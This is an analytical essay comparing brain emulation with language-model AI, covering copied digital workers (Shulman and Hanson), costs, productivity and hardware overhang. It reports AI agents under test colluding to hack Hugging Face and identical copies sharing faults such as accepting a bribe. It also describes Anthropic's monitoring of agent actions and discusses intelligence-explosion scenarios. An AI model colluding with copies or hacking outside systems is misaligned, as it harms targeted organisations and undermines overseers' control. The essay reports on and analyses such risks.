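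Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for large scanning facilities, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms. The roadmap had warned that pictures might not reveal how neurons work, but underestimated how much this would matter. It also found no apparent obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation in 2008. People could attempt one, but the worm's small nervous system made the task look easier than it was.

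### How emulation first holds up

De novo AI is clearly ahead of brain emulation. Language models write code, translate and answer questions for large numbers of people, while no emulation does any paid work. Neither route has reached human-level AI under a strict definition. For emulation to get there first, de novo AI would probably have to stall just short of human level for about twenty years.

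That estimate comes from comparing Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029 with Schons's guess for the first human emulation, the late 2040s. Schons says his date could be off by 20 to 50 years, and the date depends on first emulating a smaller animal's brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, gives three to eight years for simulating a fly or zebrafish brain and a few decades for a human one. Anton Arkhipov, who works at the institute, co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons, so the two forecasts are not independent.

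Advanced AI might bring these dates forward by designing experiments and analysing scans. But if human emulation becomes possible in the 2030s only because of human-level AI, then the AI will have arrived first.

The roadmap's own claim that human emulations should be possible before mid-century is still open. It depends on electrophysiological detail being enough, which nobody has confirmed. Schons gives a similar date for something less ambitious. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people and to lack any one person's memories and personality. Sandberg and Bostrom would have called this a "species generic" emulation, one level below a copy of a particular brain. Employers could not use it to copy a particular expert, as they do in Hanson's scenario.

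Funding may explain the order of arrival as well as technical difficulty does. A language model that is only half as good as its developers want can still earn revenue, which pays for the next one, while a half-finished brain emulation would interest mostly neuroscientists. Hanson noted that few investors would accept ten years of losses, and he expected most emulation companies to fail. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, while annual capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion. If emulation had received anything like that investment, the gap might have been smaller, although money can't make neurons grow or chemicals soak into tissue much faster.

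### Are language models a third kind of AI?

Language models learn from what people write, so some of their behaviour is very human. Earlier forecasters often treated human-like minds as a product of copying brains, and expected that AI built in other ways might be very strange. A language model can sound like a person without copying anyone's brain, and a developer can train it to sound like a particular person.

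Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on someone's diary, which might convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If it were asked about a childhood event the diary never mentioned, it would probably generate a plausible but made-up memory, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it could not. The diary model is a simulation by the roadmap's definition, because it matches some of the person's outputs without reproducing the process behind them.

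A diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the brain of the person who wrote it. A million words take up about 6 megabytes, while the roadmap's level 4 model needs 8,000 terabytes, over a billion times as much. Much of that brain data may be redundant, but the gap is still enormous. This argument applies only to recovering one individual, though. A model trained on the writing of millions of people can learn what they have in common, including how to write a contract or fix a program, and most employers don't need it to have a particular person's memories.

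In his essay, Schons says that language models are not brain simulators, because they process information differently from brains, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers. But the Allen Institute quotes him as saying that "in a sense" they are, because they reproduce some human behaviour. The second description fits the roadmap's terms better, as long as "some" is not read as "all", given the gaps in ability that Legg listed.

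"Imitator" is therefore a useful third label for what language models do, though the way developers build them makes them de novo AI. The label matters most for the safety argument, because Sandberg's hope depended on an emulation having a person's motives, and a model can write kind sentences for reasons quite unlike a kind person's. A model trained only on human text is mostly an imitator, but the label fits less well once developers reward the model for solving problems, because it may then find methods that no person ever wrote down.

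## Copied digital workers: the 2010 superorganism argument

The owner of an AI worker can copy it, whether it began as a scanned brain or a trained network. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman considered how copying emulated workers would affect work, war and government. He thought emulations probably wouldn't be the first advanced AI, but much of his reasoning applies to other software. In a January 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he made the same argument about any program that could replace people in almost every job.

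Shulman used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each willing to be deleted to serve the group's aims. He compared them to social insects, such as honeybees that die defending their hive.

He had already raised a related worry in a November 2008 blog post, which is summarised in MinibearRex's *"Evicting" brain emulations* (2012). Owners would keep replacing their emulations with slightly better ones. Unlike the workers in the 2010 paper, the old emulations would object, and they could be dangerous if they were smarter, faster and more united than people.

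### The argument in steps

People's productivity varies because they get tired, bored and distracted. The owner of an emulation could save its state regularly and find the saved state that worked best. For each short job, the owner would start a copy from that state, delete it afterwards and run the next copy on the same computer. For a longer job, one copy could first study the background material, and the owner would then save its state and start a new copy from there for each part of the job. Shulman thought this might increase output several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour.

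Owners could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. They could alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery, which would leave most copies impaired or mentally ill but might improve a few. These improvements would accumulate, whereas saving a worker at its peak raises output only once. Some would work only on copies of the same person, which would favour large families of copies.

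Both methods require an enormous number of deletions, and a copy that cared about its own survival would rather escape than be deleted. Shulman thought some people already held views that would let them accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that psychological continuity matters more than strict personal identity. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who agreed might regard the deletion of a day-old copy as the loss of one day's memories, though Shulman noted that the survey didn't ask about copies that exist side by side. A copy might also accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death, if other copies could carry on its life.

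Shared motives would then make the copies easier to organise. An owner could test one saved copy thoroughly, make any number of workers with the same loyalties and delete each worker before its values drifted. Such a group could cooperate without courts or contracts. It could, for instance, limit its own numbers to keep its wages high. An ordinary software company would need copyright law to stop others from making copies.

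The last step in the argument is competition. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined a contract lawyer willing to copy herself as long as each copy could earn an acceptable living. Even a few such people would push the pay of all contract lawyers down to about the lowest wage one of them would accept. Shulman added that groups willing to accept deletion would then drive out the others. Suppose wages have fallen to $3 an hour, just enough to rent the computer an emulation runs on. A group that gets 20% more work out of the same computer earns $3.60 an hour and can offer $3.50 an hour in rent, which its rivals can't afford.

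### Armies, police and treaties

Shulman relied on Hanson's estimate that an emulation economy might double every few weeks. In a talk, Hanson compared doubling every month with the present rate of about once every 15 years. The present rate is growth of about 4.7% a year, while an economy that doubled monthly would be 4,096 times larger after a year. A country that banned disposable workers could therefore fall hopelessly behind one that allowed them, and governments would be under pressure to drop such bans.

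Shulman also gave the example of a country that could destroy its enemy with a surprise attack, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would find this horrifying. A superorganism might regard it as little worse than the deletions of a normal working day, since it could replace the lost members once it had new hardware. Growing back from 10% to full size takes 3.3 doublings, or about ten weeks if the population doubles every three weeks. However, nuclear weapons would also destroy the factories and data centres needed for the recovery, which weakens the example.

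A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with copies of one reliable saved state, perhaps with one officer for every other resident. Shulman thought such a force could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Such copies could also enforce treaties between two countries that distrusted each other. The countries could set up joint inspection teams, limit the inspectors to short public messages and regularly return them to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't take military secrets home.

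Agreements of this kind might eventually produce what Bostrom called a "singleton", an authority with no effective rivals. Shulman thought a singleton could stop competition from wearing away everything people value, but could also impose bad values permanently. He therefore suggested choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (October 2011), Hanson agreed that copying would matter a great deal but thought Shulman had exaggerated how far shared values would spread. Families and small teams share values more than large companies do, and large companies more than nations. Hanson took this as evidence that loyalty takes a lot of resources to maintain on a large scale. He also pointed out that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

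His second objection was that if an owner allows only short-lived copies of one central worker, the copies can't adapt to different jobs. If the owner lets them adapt, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned back into one mind. A worker who is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits anyway. An emulation could agree before it was copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay its rent. Families of copies would already need property rights to protect themselves from other families, so extending those rights to dealings within the family would take little extra effort. In an addendum, he accepted that many copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better, but he saw no reason this would lead to a world government.

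Hanson was closer to Shulman on the details of work when he described a whole emulation economy in *The Age of Em* (2016). In the book, most work is done by "spurs", copies that owners create at the start of a working day and end or retire by its close. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but what they learn is lost. Copies of the same person form "clans" whose members trust each other more than identical twins do today. Yet clans still form shifting political coalitions, and emulations still fear the destruction of war.

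Hanson also expected it to be cheap to retire workers by running them very slowly, so an owner could replace a worker without deleting it. *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* describes the same alternative.

Shulman and Hanson mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to keep the values of many copies the same and to combine what different copies learn. Language models provide some evidence about both questions.

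### Fresh copies of one model

A language model's weights, the adjustable numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while it works. Every running copy, or "instance", therefore starts from the same weights, so its owner doesn't need to choose a well-rested state to copy. During long jobs, a model may still lose track of things that came up much earlier, so engineers often give the next part of the job to a fresh instance along with a summary. They can also load a set of documents once, save the result and start many instances from it, much as Shulman suggested for longer jobs.

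Most of these jobs are short. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time in early 2026. Only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. Models have since become capable of much longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

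Companies now run agents on at least the scale of Shulman's "thousands of copies." Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company also said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

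The experiments on copies that Shulman described closely resemble the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards the best attempts. The main difference is that developers usually combine lessons from many attempts into a single set of weights instead of picking one winning copy. This is strong evidence that Shulman was right about the value of testing software workers in bulk, although these workers are not emulations.

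The way developers train new models is also evidence against Hanson's view that lessons would be hard to merge. They can collect successful work from many instances and train the next version on all of it. Between training runs, though, an instance that has spent an hour working out how a company's software is organised loses that knowledge when the task ends, unless it has left notes. Anthropic counted more than 3,000 kinds of work task in a sample of conversations with Claude, so one family of models can do a wide range of jobs without a separately trained specialist for each.

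Shulman's argument starts from the problem that workers don't want to die, which has hardly affected AI companies. A language model can write like someone who fears death because it learned from text by people who do, but companies don't ask an instance's permission before shutting it down. Every AI company can treat instances as disposable, so doing so gives none of them an advantage over the others. In Shulman's argument, competition between self-sacrificing and self-interested groups was supposed to produce disposable workers, but AI companies got them without that competition.

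An objection to Hanson from the economist Bryan Caplan fits this history better. He argued in Econlib (2016) that employers would choose the most compliant people to copy in the first place. AI developers don't have to find such people, since they can train a model to be helpful before selling access to it.

### Do copies share aims?

Two instances of the same model have the same weights but may have opposite goals. For example, a buyer could use one to negotiate a price down while the seller used another to keep it up. An emulation would already have loyalties from its memories of its family and past, whereas a language model gets general habits from training and many of its immediate aims from its instructions.

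Testing one instance reveals less about the others than Shulman hoped, because instances may receive different instructions and their behaviour can diverge as they work. In August 2026 Anthropic's monitoring software screened every action before an agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Mint reports that a second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and sent about 50 to people. The monitoring is also meant to catch problems that build up gradually across several agents.

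A blocked action could be an honest mistake or a false alarm, so these numbers don't measure disloyalty. But they fit Hanson's view that keeping many copies in line takes continuing effort.

Copies can also cooperate with each other against their owner's wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test acted together to hack the AI company Hugging Face, an incident Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Agents may cooperate simply because they are working on similar tasks, so this is weak evidence that copies share lasting aims. It is better evidence that copies can cooperate with each other without being loyal to their employer.

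Identical copies can also share faults. If each of 1,000 human police officers independently has a 1% chance of accepting a certain bribe, about ten will probably accept it. If there is a 1% chance that a model has a weakness for the same bribe, and 1,000 identical copies receive the offer, most likely none will accept, but there is a 1% chance that they all will. A government could cope with ten corrupt officers much more easily than with a thousand.

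Shulman's claims about armies, police and treaties remain untested, because no government has replaced these institutions with copies of a single model. For now, the companies that control the weights hold most of the power that comes from copying. They decide how many instances to run and receive the money that an emulation in Hanson's scenario would earn as wages.

### What a digital worker costs

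Hanson gave a simple rule for an emulation's wage in an interview with Gizmodo:

wage = hardware cost + training cost ÷ number of trained copies + whatever extra is needed to attract a competing worker

The middle term shrinks as the number of copies grows. If training costs $1 million and each copy works for 2,000 hours, ten copies must each earn an extra $50 an hour to pay it back. With 100,000 copies, each must earn an extra half a cent an hour.

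The price of using a language model follows much the same rule. Developers usually charge by the token, so a task that needs more computing costs more. If a model costs $1 billion to train and customers buy 100 trillion tokens, the developer must put $10 from the sale of each million tokens towards training. If customers buy ten times as many, that amount falls to $1. A developer whose model is clearly better than the others can charge more, but competition pushes prices towards the cost of the hardware.

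Hardware is not always cheap, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. That is $22.50 an hour per agent, more than many people earn. If an early emulation needed 10,000 chips, renting them at even $1 an hour each would cost $10,000 an hour. Copying would push wages below what a person can live on only after the hardware had become much cheaper.

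The nine agents closed 97% of the gap between a starting score and a target, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This is an impressive result on a research problem, but the agents worked about 800 hours in total, while two people working ordinary hours put in about 80 in a week. The agents could also use the score to check their progress, and much research has no such score.

Human wages in general have not fallen to the cost of renting computers. Shulman's forecast assumed software that could do almost any job, so it remains untested. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, also expected wages to rise at first, while machines mostly helped people do their jobs, and to fall only once machines replaced people in most jobs.

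### Productivity, employment and growth

Agents have had the most obvious effect in software development. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that showed signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and spring 2026, and that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Other industries were only beginning to try agents in early 2026, according to The Decoder.

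In just over half of the Claude conversations that Anthropic sampled for a report published in January 2026, people worked with Claude or learned from it instead of handing over the whole task, but businesses that connect Claude to their software mostly use it to automate tasks. These figures are consistent with Hanson's early stage, but they are weak evidence about employment, because a company that automates a task may dismiss the person who did it, give that person other work, or take on more customers.

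Better evidence about productivity inside Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation. Its main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this explanation.

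In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is hard to reconcile with progress that was only about twice as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a rough guess that making researchers work five times as fast would double overall progress. By that guess, the true gain was less than half of what the staff reported.

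Part of the difference may come from work that agents don't speed up. If agents do 80% of a project 50 times faster and people do the remaining 20% at their old pace, the project takes 21.6% as long as before (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 50), which is less than five times faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* identifies human code review as one such bottleneck at Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, but concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

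Even this is far from an economy that doubles in weeks. The computing power of the largest single data centre, one of the fastest-growing quantities in the industry, has doubled about every seven months, and the world economy still grows by only a few per cent a year. Hanson based his estimate of a few weeks partly on how long factories would need to produce their own weight in new equipment. A company can start another instance of a language model in seconds, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

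## Hardware overhang: the 2010 argument about early and late AI

A company can copy its best AI in seconds, but every running copy needs chips. The effect of the first human-level AI will therefore depend partly on how much computing power exists when it arrives. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg argued that the changes AI caused would be gradual at first if it came early and sudden if it came late.

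The hardware argument holds that cheap chips lead to human-level AI within a few decades, and that human-level AI then leads to an intelligence explosion. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg considered the steps one at a time. He thought chips would probably keep improving, and he was amazed at how optimistic the semiconductor industry's latest plans were. He found the step from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion moderately plausible, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because humans did not evolve to be good at AI research. Critics usually attacked the middle step, from cheap chips to human-level AI.

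Supporters of the middle step had some evidence. Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get better machines. He predicted that cheap computers would match the brain's power in the 2020s. His argument implied that software should follow hardware with little delay. If he was wrong, computers might pass the brain's power decades before anyone knew how to write the software.

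### How late software creates an overhang

Shulman and Sandberg asked what each view implied about spare computing power on the day the first human-level AI starts running.

If hardware is the limit, researchers already know roughly what to build, and they build the AI as soon as the richest project can afford a big enough machine. Sandberg imagined a successor to Google's servers or to Sequoia, a supercomputer then planned for an American government laboratory. The AI would take up most of the machine, leaving little room for more copies. Its owners could add copies only as chips improved, so the intelligence explosion would at first go no faster than Moore's law.

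Now suppose AI progress is limited by insight. Chips keep improving while researchers search for the missing idea, and by the time somebody finds it, computers are far more powerful than the AI needs, a surplus called the hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as having enough hardware for many powerful AI systems by the time the software exists. The hardware's owners could immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions, and set them to work on AI research.

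If computing power per dollar doubles at a steady rate, the size of the surplus is easy to calculate:

copies on the first day = 2^(years of delay ÷ years per doubling)

Suppose human-level AI needs a $100 million computer in 2030, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. If the software is ready in 2030, $100 million runs one copy then and two copies two years later. If the software is not ready until 2050, $100 million runs about 1,000 copies on the first day.

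The World Wide Web is a familiar example of the same effect. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes its rapid spread to equipment people already had. Offices and homes were full of computers, many connected to modems, so people could run the new software immediately.

Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently that AI would arrive late but smoothly. "Late" has to mean late relative to the hardware. If the brain does far more computing than most people thought, AI could arrive in 2070 and still be limited by a lack of computing power.

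The argument is also in some tension with itself. Sandberg thought AI might come late because research has serial bottlenecks, steps that people must take one after another. He doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 working for ten, because experiments take time and later work depends on their results. But the same bottlenecks would slow down 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. Faster copies would finish the thinking sooner but would still have to wait for experiments. A large overhang therefore makes sudden change possible but doesn't guarantee it.

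### What Sandberg wanted to do about it

Sandberg considered a sudden arrival dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AI docile, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to neglect safety.

He preferred early AI, and his suggestions in *Why early singularities are softer* follow from that. One was to remove the software obstacles as soon as possible, though he admitted that if this were easy, somebody would have done it. Another was to speed up brain emulation, which he hoped would be limited by hardware and so arrive gradually. But neuroscientists might get stuck too, and then emulation would also have a hardware overhang.

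He also thought slow progress in AI should be taken as a warning. If software seemed to be the obstacle, the world would need institutions ready for a late breakthrough, including incentives to limit arms races and researchers who recognised the danger. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to do that. He was pessimistic about all of these measures because few people would pay for decades to guard against something that seemed unlikely.

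### Hardware gains and software gains

Much of the talk was about whether faster hardware had improved AI in the past. Faster hardware had clearly helped with chess, text processing, computer vision and larger datasets, but in many fields the link was weak, and better software often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970 computing power had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about 20-fold, but Sandberg saw no equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

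That comparison may make hardware look less important than it is. If every tenfold increase in computing brings the same gain, a billionfold increase brings only nine times that gain. Some AI programs improve this way. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites studies of speech transcription in which the error rate fell by a constant amount each time the training data grew by a constant factor.

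Katja Grace, then a visiting researcher at MIRI, wrote this group's first systematic report on the question. She collected records from fields where progress is easy to measure and, where she could, separated the contribution of better algorithms from that of better hardware.

| Field | Progress | Hardware's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 5–15% a year in recent contests | Not estimated |
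| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | About half, with noisy data |
| Go | About one stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year for two decades | Unclear; computing power rose 10,000-fold |
| Physics simulations | Large but uneven speedups | About half |
| Optimisation with whole numbers | Speed doubled roughly every year | None; the tests used the same modern hardware |
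| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Elo ratings measure playing strength. A 50-point advantage gives a player an expected score of about 57%, and a 500-point advantage, or ten years' progress, gives about 95%.

Overall, Grace found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms accounted for a third to a half of the combined progress. She also found that progress was fairly smooth over periods of several years, although individual years varied a lot. Both findings count against the idea that researchers wait decades for one great insight.

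Her sample probably overstates progress in algorithms, as she warned, because people set up benchmarks for problems on which they expect progress, and some of her data came from reports written to advertise fast improvement. Others made much stronger claims at the time. In 2010 a council of scientific advisers to the American president wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded those from faster processors. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) cites this statement as an example of bold claims about algorithms. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* repeats the council's best-known example, a production-planning problem that computers came to solve about 43 million times faster, with algorithms providing a factor of about 43,000 and hardware about 1,000. But people singled out this one problem after they knew how well it had gone.

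Grace also reproduces an email in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun described the 2012 ImageNet result that started the deep-learning era. Hinton's team got about 15% of the answers wrong, while everyone else got about 25% wrong. LeCun said the team had used his "good old convolutional net", an already well-established kind of neural network. They had written very efficient code for graphics chips, trained on a large dataset and spent eight months trying out tricks.

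This history supports Moravec's side of the argument, since the central idea already existed but needed more data and computing to succeed. It also shows that progress can come in jumps even when hardware is the limit. The winning program needed only about a week on a single machine, so other groups could have obtained enough computing power, but they had not tried using it that way.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

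Researchers now usually measure progress in language-model algorithms by how much less training compute a new model needs to match an older one. Published estimates of the yearly reduction include about threefold, about sixfold, and between 16-fold and 60-fold. The lowest falls within Epoch's 2024 estimate, which works out to between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

Under these estimates, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 FLOP in two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, but less than 3 × 10^22 FLOP if it falls 60-fold a year.

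The disagreement is partly about what to hold constant. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares two estimates for programs that classify images. OpenAI fixed a level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or 1.7-fold a year, while Epoch found a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. Davidson suspects that some new algorithms work only on recently available, larger machines. Tracking the best models may therefore count gains that also needed new hardware as algorithmic progress, while a fixed performance target excludes those gains.

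Estimates also depend on the test used. An estimate based on how well a model predicts text misses most of the benefit of later training on instructions and tasks. Scores on mathematics or programming problems capture that benefit, but they may also reflect training on very similar problems.

The highest numbers are most plausible as estimates of how much compute developers save when catching up. A small company can train its model on a larger model's answers and copy methods that others have shown to work. If researchers count only the small model's training compute, the saving looks enormous. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. A follower could therefore achieve a 60-fold saving even if the leaders' own methods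 were improving much more slowly.

### Does the early case fit what happened?

The recent history of AI looks much more like the early case than the late one. Developers have known since about 2020 that larger models trained on more text tend to be better, and they have built them about as fast as they could raise the money. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending.

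Few suitable chips are sitting idle, either. PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, guessed that the gap between supply and demand for computing was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. He can't have meant that it would keep growing at that rate for long, because even 1% a day would make the gap about 38 times as large after a year. But TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, did appear to be close to full capacity.

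The early case fits the 2010s less well. If the best program of 2012 needed one machine for a week, AI researchers were using far less computing power than a government or large company could afford. There was a kind of overhang, mostly of money that nobody had yet chosen to spend, and developers took more than a decade to use it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why such spending tends to rise in steps. Investors don't know what a much larger model will earn, so they pay for a somewhat larger one, look at the returns and decide again. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in scale also adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product.

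Shulman and Sandberg's argument does not account for this caution. In their late case, the owner of the first human-level AI would presumably be confident enough to use every available chip. Nobody had that confidence in weaker systems, and the unused capacity led to fast growth instead of a jump.

Progress in ability has also been fairly continuous. At the recent pace of Epoch's capabilities index, two years of progress amounts to 28 points, and no single release has come close to adding that much. Even the first reasoning models sped up the index's growth without causing a large jump. However, the index averages many tests and can hide sudden gains in one skill, so it is better evidence about general ability than about any particular danger.

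AI now appears to speed up AI research, but METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up far less than staff estimates of their own productivity would suggest. Sandberg's serial bottlenecks would produce this kind of gap, because an engineer who writes code much faster must still wait for a training run to finish. According to Fudan University, Anthropic expects humans to be less involved once AI systems can build their own successors, so the bottlenecks may not last.

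Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion concerns what happens after human-level AI arrives, so it remains open. The condition for the early case has held so far, which gives some reason to expect a gradual start. But the prediction that growth would initially follow Moore's law already looks too low. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year. Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and better algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year.

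Better algorithms could also make an early arrival sudden. Forethought argues that the feedback from AI doing AI research might speed up progress abruptly, even without new chips. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* focuses on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately but need a long time to manufacture a better chip. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such a process would fit more than three years of ordinary progress into one.

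The main objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a fixed stock of chips would soon hold them back. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that this would happen eventually but argues that there is a good chance it would happen only late in the process. Nobody has tested this. In 2010 Sandberg himself found a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur (quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). There are more models now, but their results depend heavily on how much each researcher, human or AI, gains from extra computing.

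### Six million copies

The argument about the early case has a problem even if algorithms don't improve. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that a project that could barely afford the first AI could not afford many copies. This is reasonable for a brain emulation, because the brain has already done the learning and nearly all the computing goes into running the emulation. But the machines that train a language model can run many copies of it afterwards.

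This example assumes that a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, lasts 100 days and produces a model with 10^11 active parameters. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, since many models use only part of the network at a time. Running the model takes about two operations per active parameter per token.

- A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so the machines averaged about 5.8 × 10^19 FLOPS.
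- Each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so they could produce 2.9 × 10^8 tokens a second.
- If each copy works at 50 tokens a second, they could run about 5.8 million copies.

Fifty tokens a second is roughly 2,000 words a minute, far faster than anyone can type.

The calculation assumes that the machines do useful work at the same rate as in training and that memory is never a limit. In practice, the memory wall slows chips that run a model, and each copy needs extra memory for the text it is working on. If the machines worked at a tenth of the training rate, there would be about 580,000 copies.

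The size of the model matters just as much. Each token takes three times as much computing in training as in running, so if all the training consists of reading text, the number of parameters cancels out:

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second for each copy)

For Llama 3.1, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, this calculation gives about 108,000 copies, assuming the same 100 days. A model with 10^11 active parameters would need to train on about 830 trillion tokens to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 50 times as many as Llama 3.1. So the six million figure applies to a developer that spends much of its computing on having a small model practise tasks. With 10^12 active parameters, the same run would give about 580,000 copies.

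All of these numbers are far higher than the few copies in the early case. One reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics chips to train and could run on about eight. The reader added that the gap grows with scale, because a model three times larger needs three times as much computing power to run each copy but nine times as much to train, since it also needs more data. AI Impacts replied that nobody might have an ability before a single training run, and afterward anyone with the model's weights could run many copies that have it.

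For human-level AI, this would weaken the case for a gradual start. Davidson and Houlden consider an explosion that begins with 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and ends with 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. Their starting number is much smaller than six million, but these AIs would be expert researchers working at high speed. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers.

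A late arrival would still be more extreme. If the software for the six-million-copy model came ten years after the hardware became affordable, and computing power per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, the same budget would buy 27 times as much computing, enough to run about 160 million copies on the first day.

### Overhang in the debate about pausing AI

The term spread quickly after 2010. In *Future technology*, Wood (2011) describes a talk that April by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn said the overhang grew every year that the AI algorithm remained unsolved. He expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, with an internet full of other computers to take over.

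*Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) reports that researchers had come to use several definitions of the term, and suggests measuring an overhang by how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs. By this measure, a deliberate pause could create an overhang.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) sets out the argument. If governments banned training models larger than existing ones for some period, chips would keep improving, and companies could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended. AI would then advance in one big jump instead of several small steps, leaving less chance to find faults in relatively simple models first. However, researchers would have had extra time to learn how to control AI.

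The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagined three generations of chips in three years, each four times as good as the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing. At Epoch's rate of a doubling every 2.1 years, a billion dollars would buy about 2.7 times as much after three years. If researchers also kept improving algorithms threefold a year, it would buy the equivalent of about 73 times as much (2.7 × 3³). Companies might also keep buying chips to serve their customers, then use them all for training when the pause ended.

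AI Impacts argued that a pause would be followed by a burst of progress only if the limit ended suddenly and developers could catch up with where they would otherwise have been. It expected them to catch up only partly, because a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a team that had already done one of 10^27. A pause would also cut off the revenue and investment that each better model brings in.

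AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for precedents. The closest match was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963 and then rose very fast for two years. The Second World War had stopped the record attempts while engineers developed jet engines, which drivers later put in cars. A follow-up comment adds the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, between the world wars as examples. None of the other great powers' navies showed the pattern.

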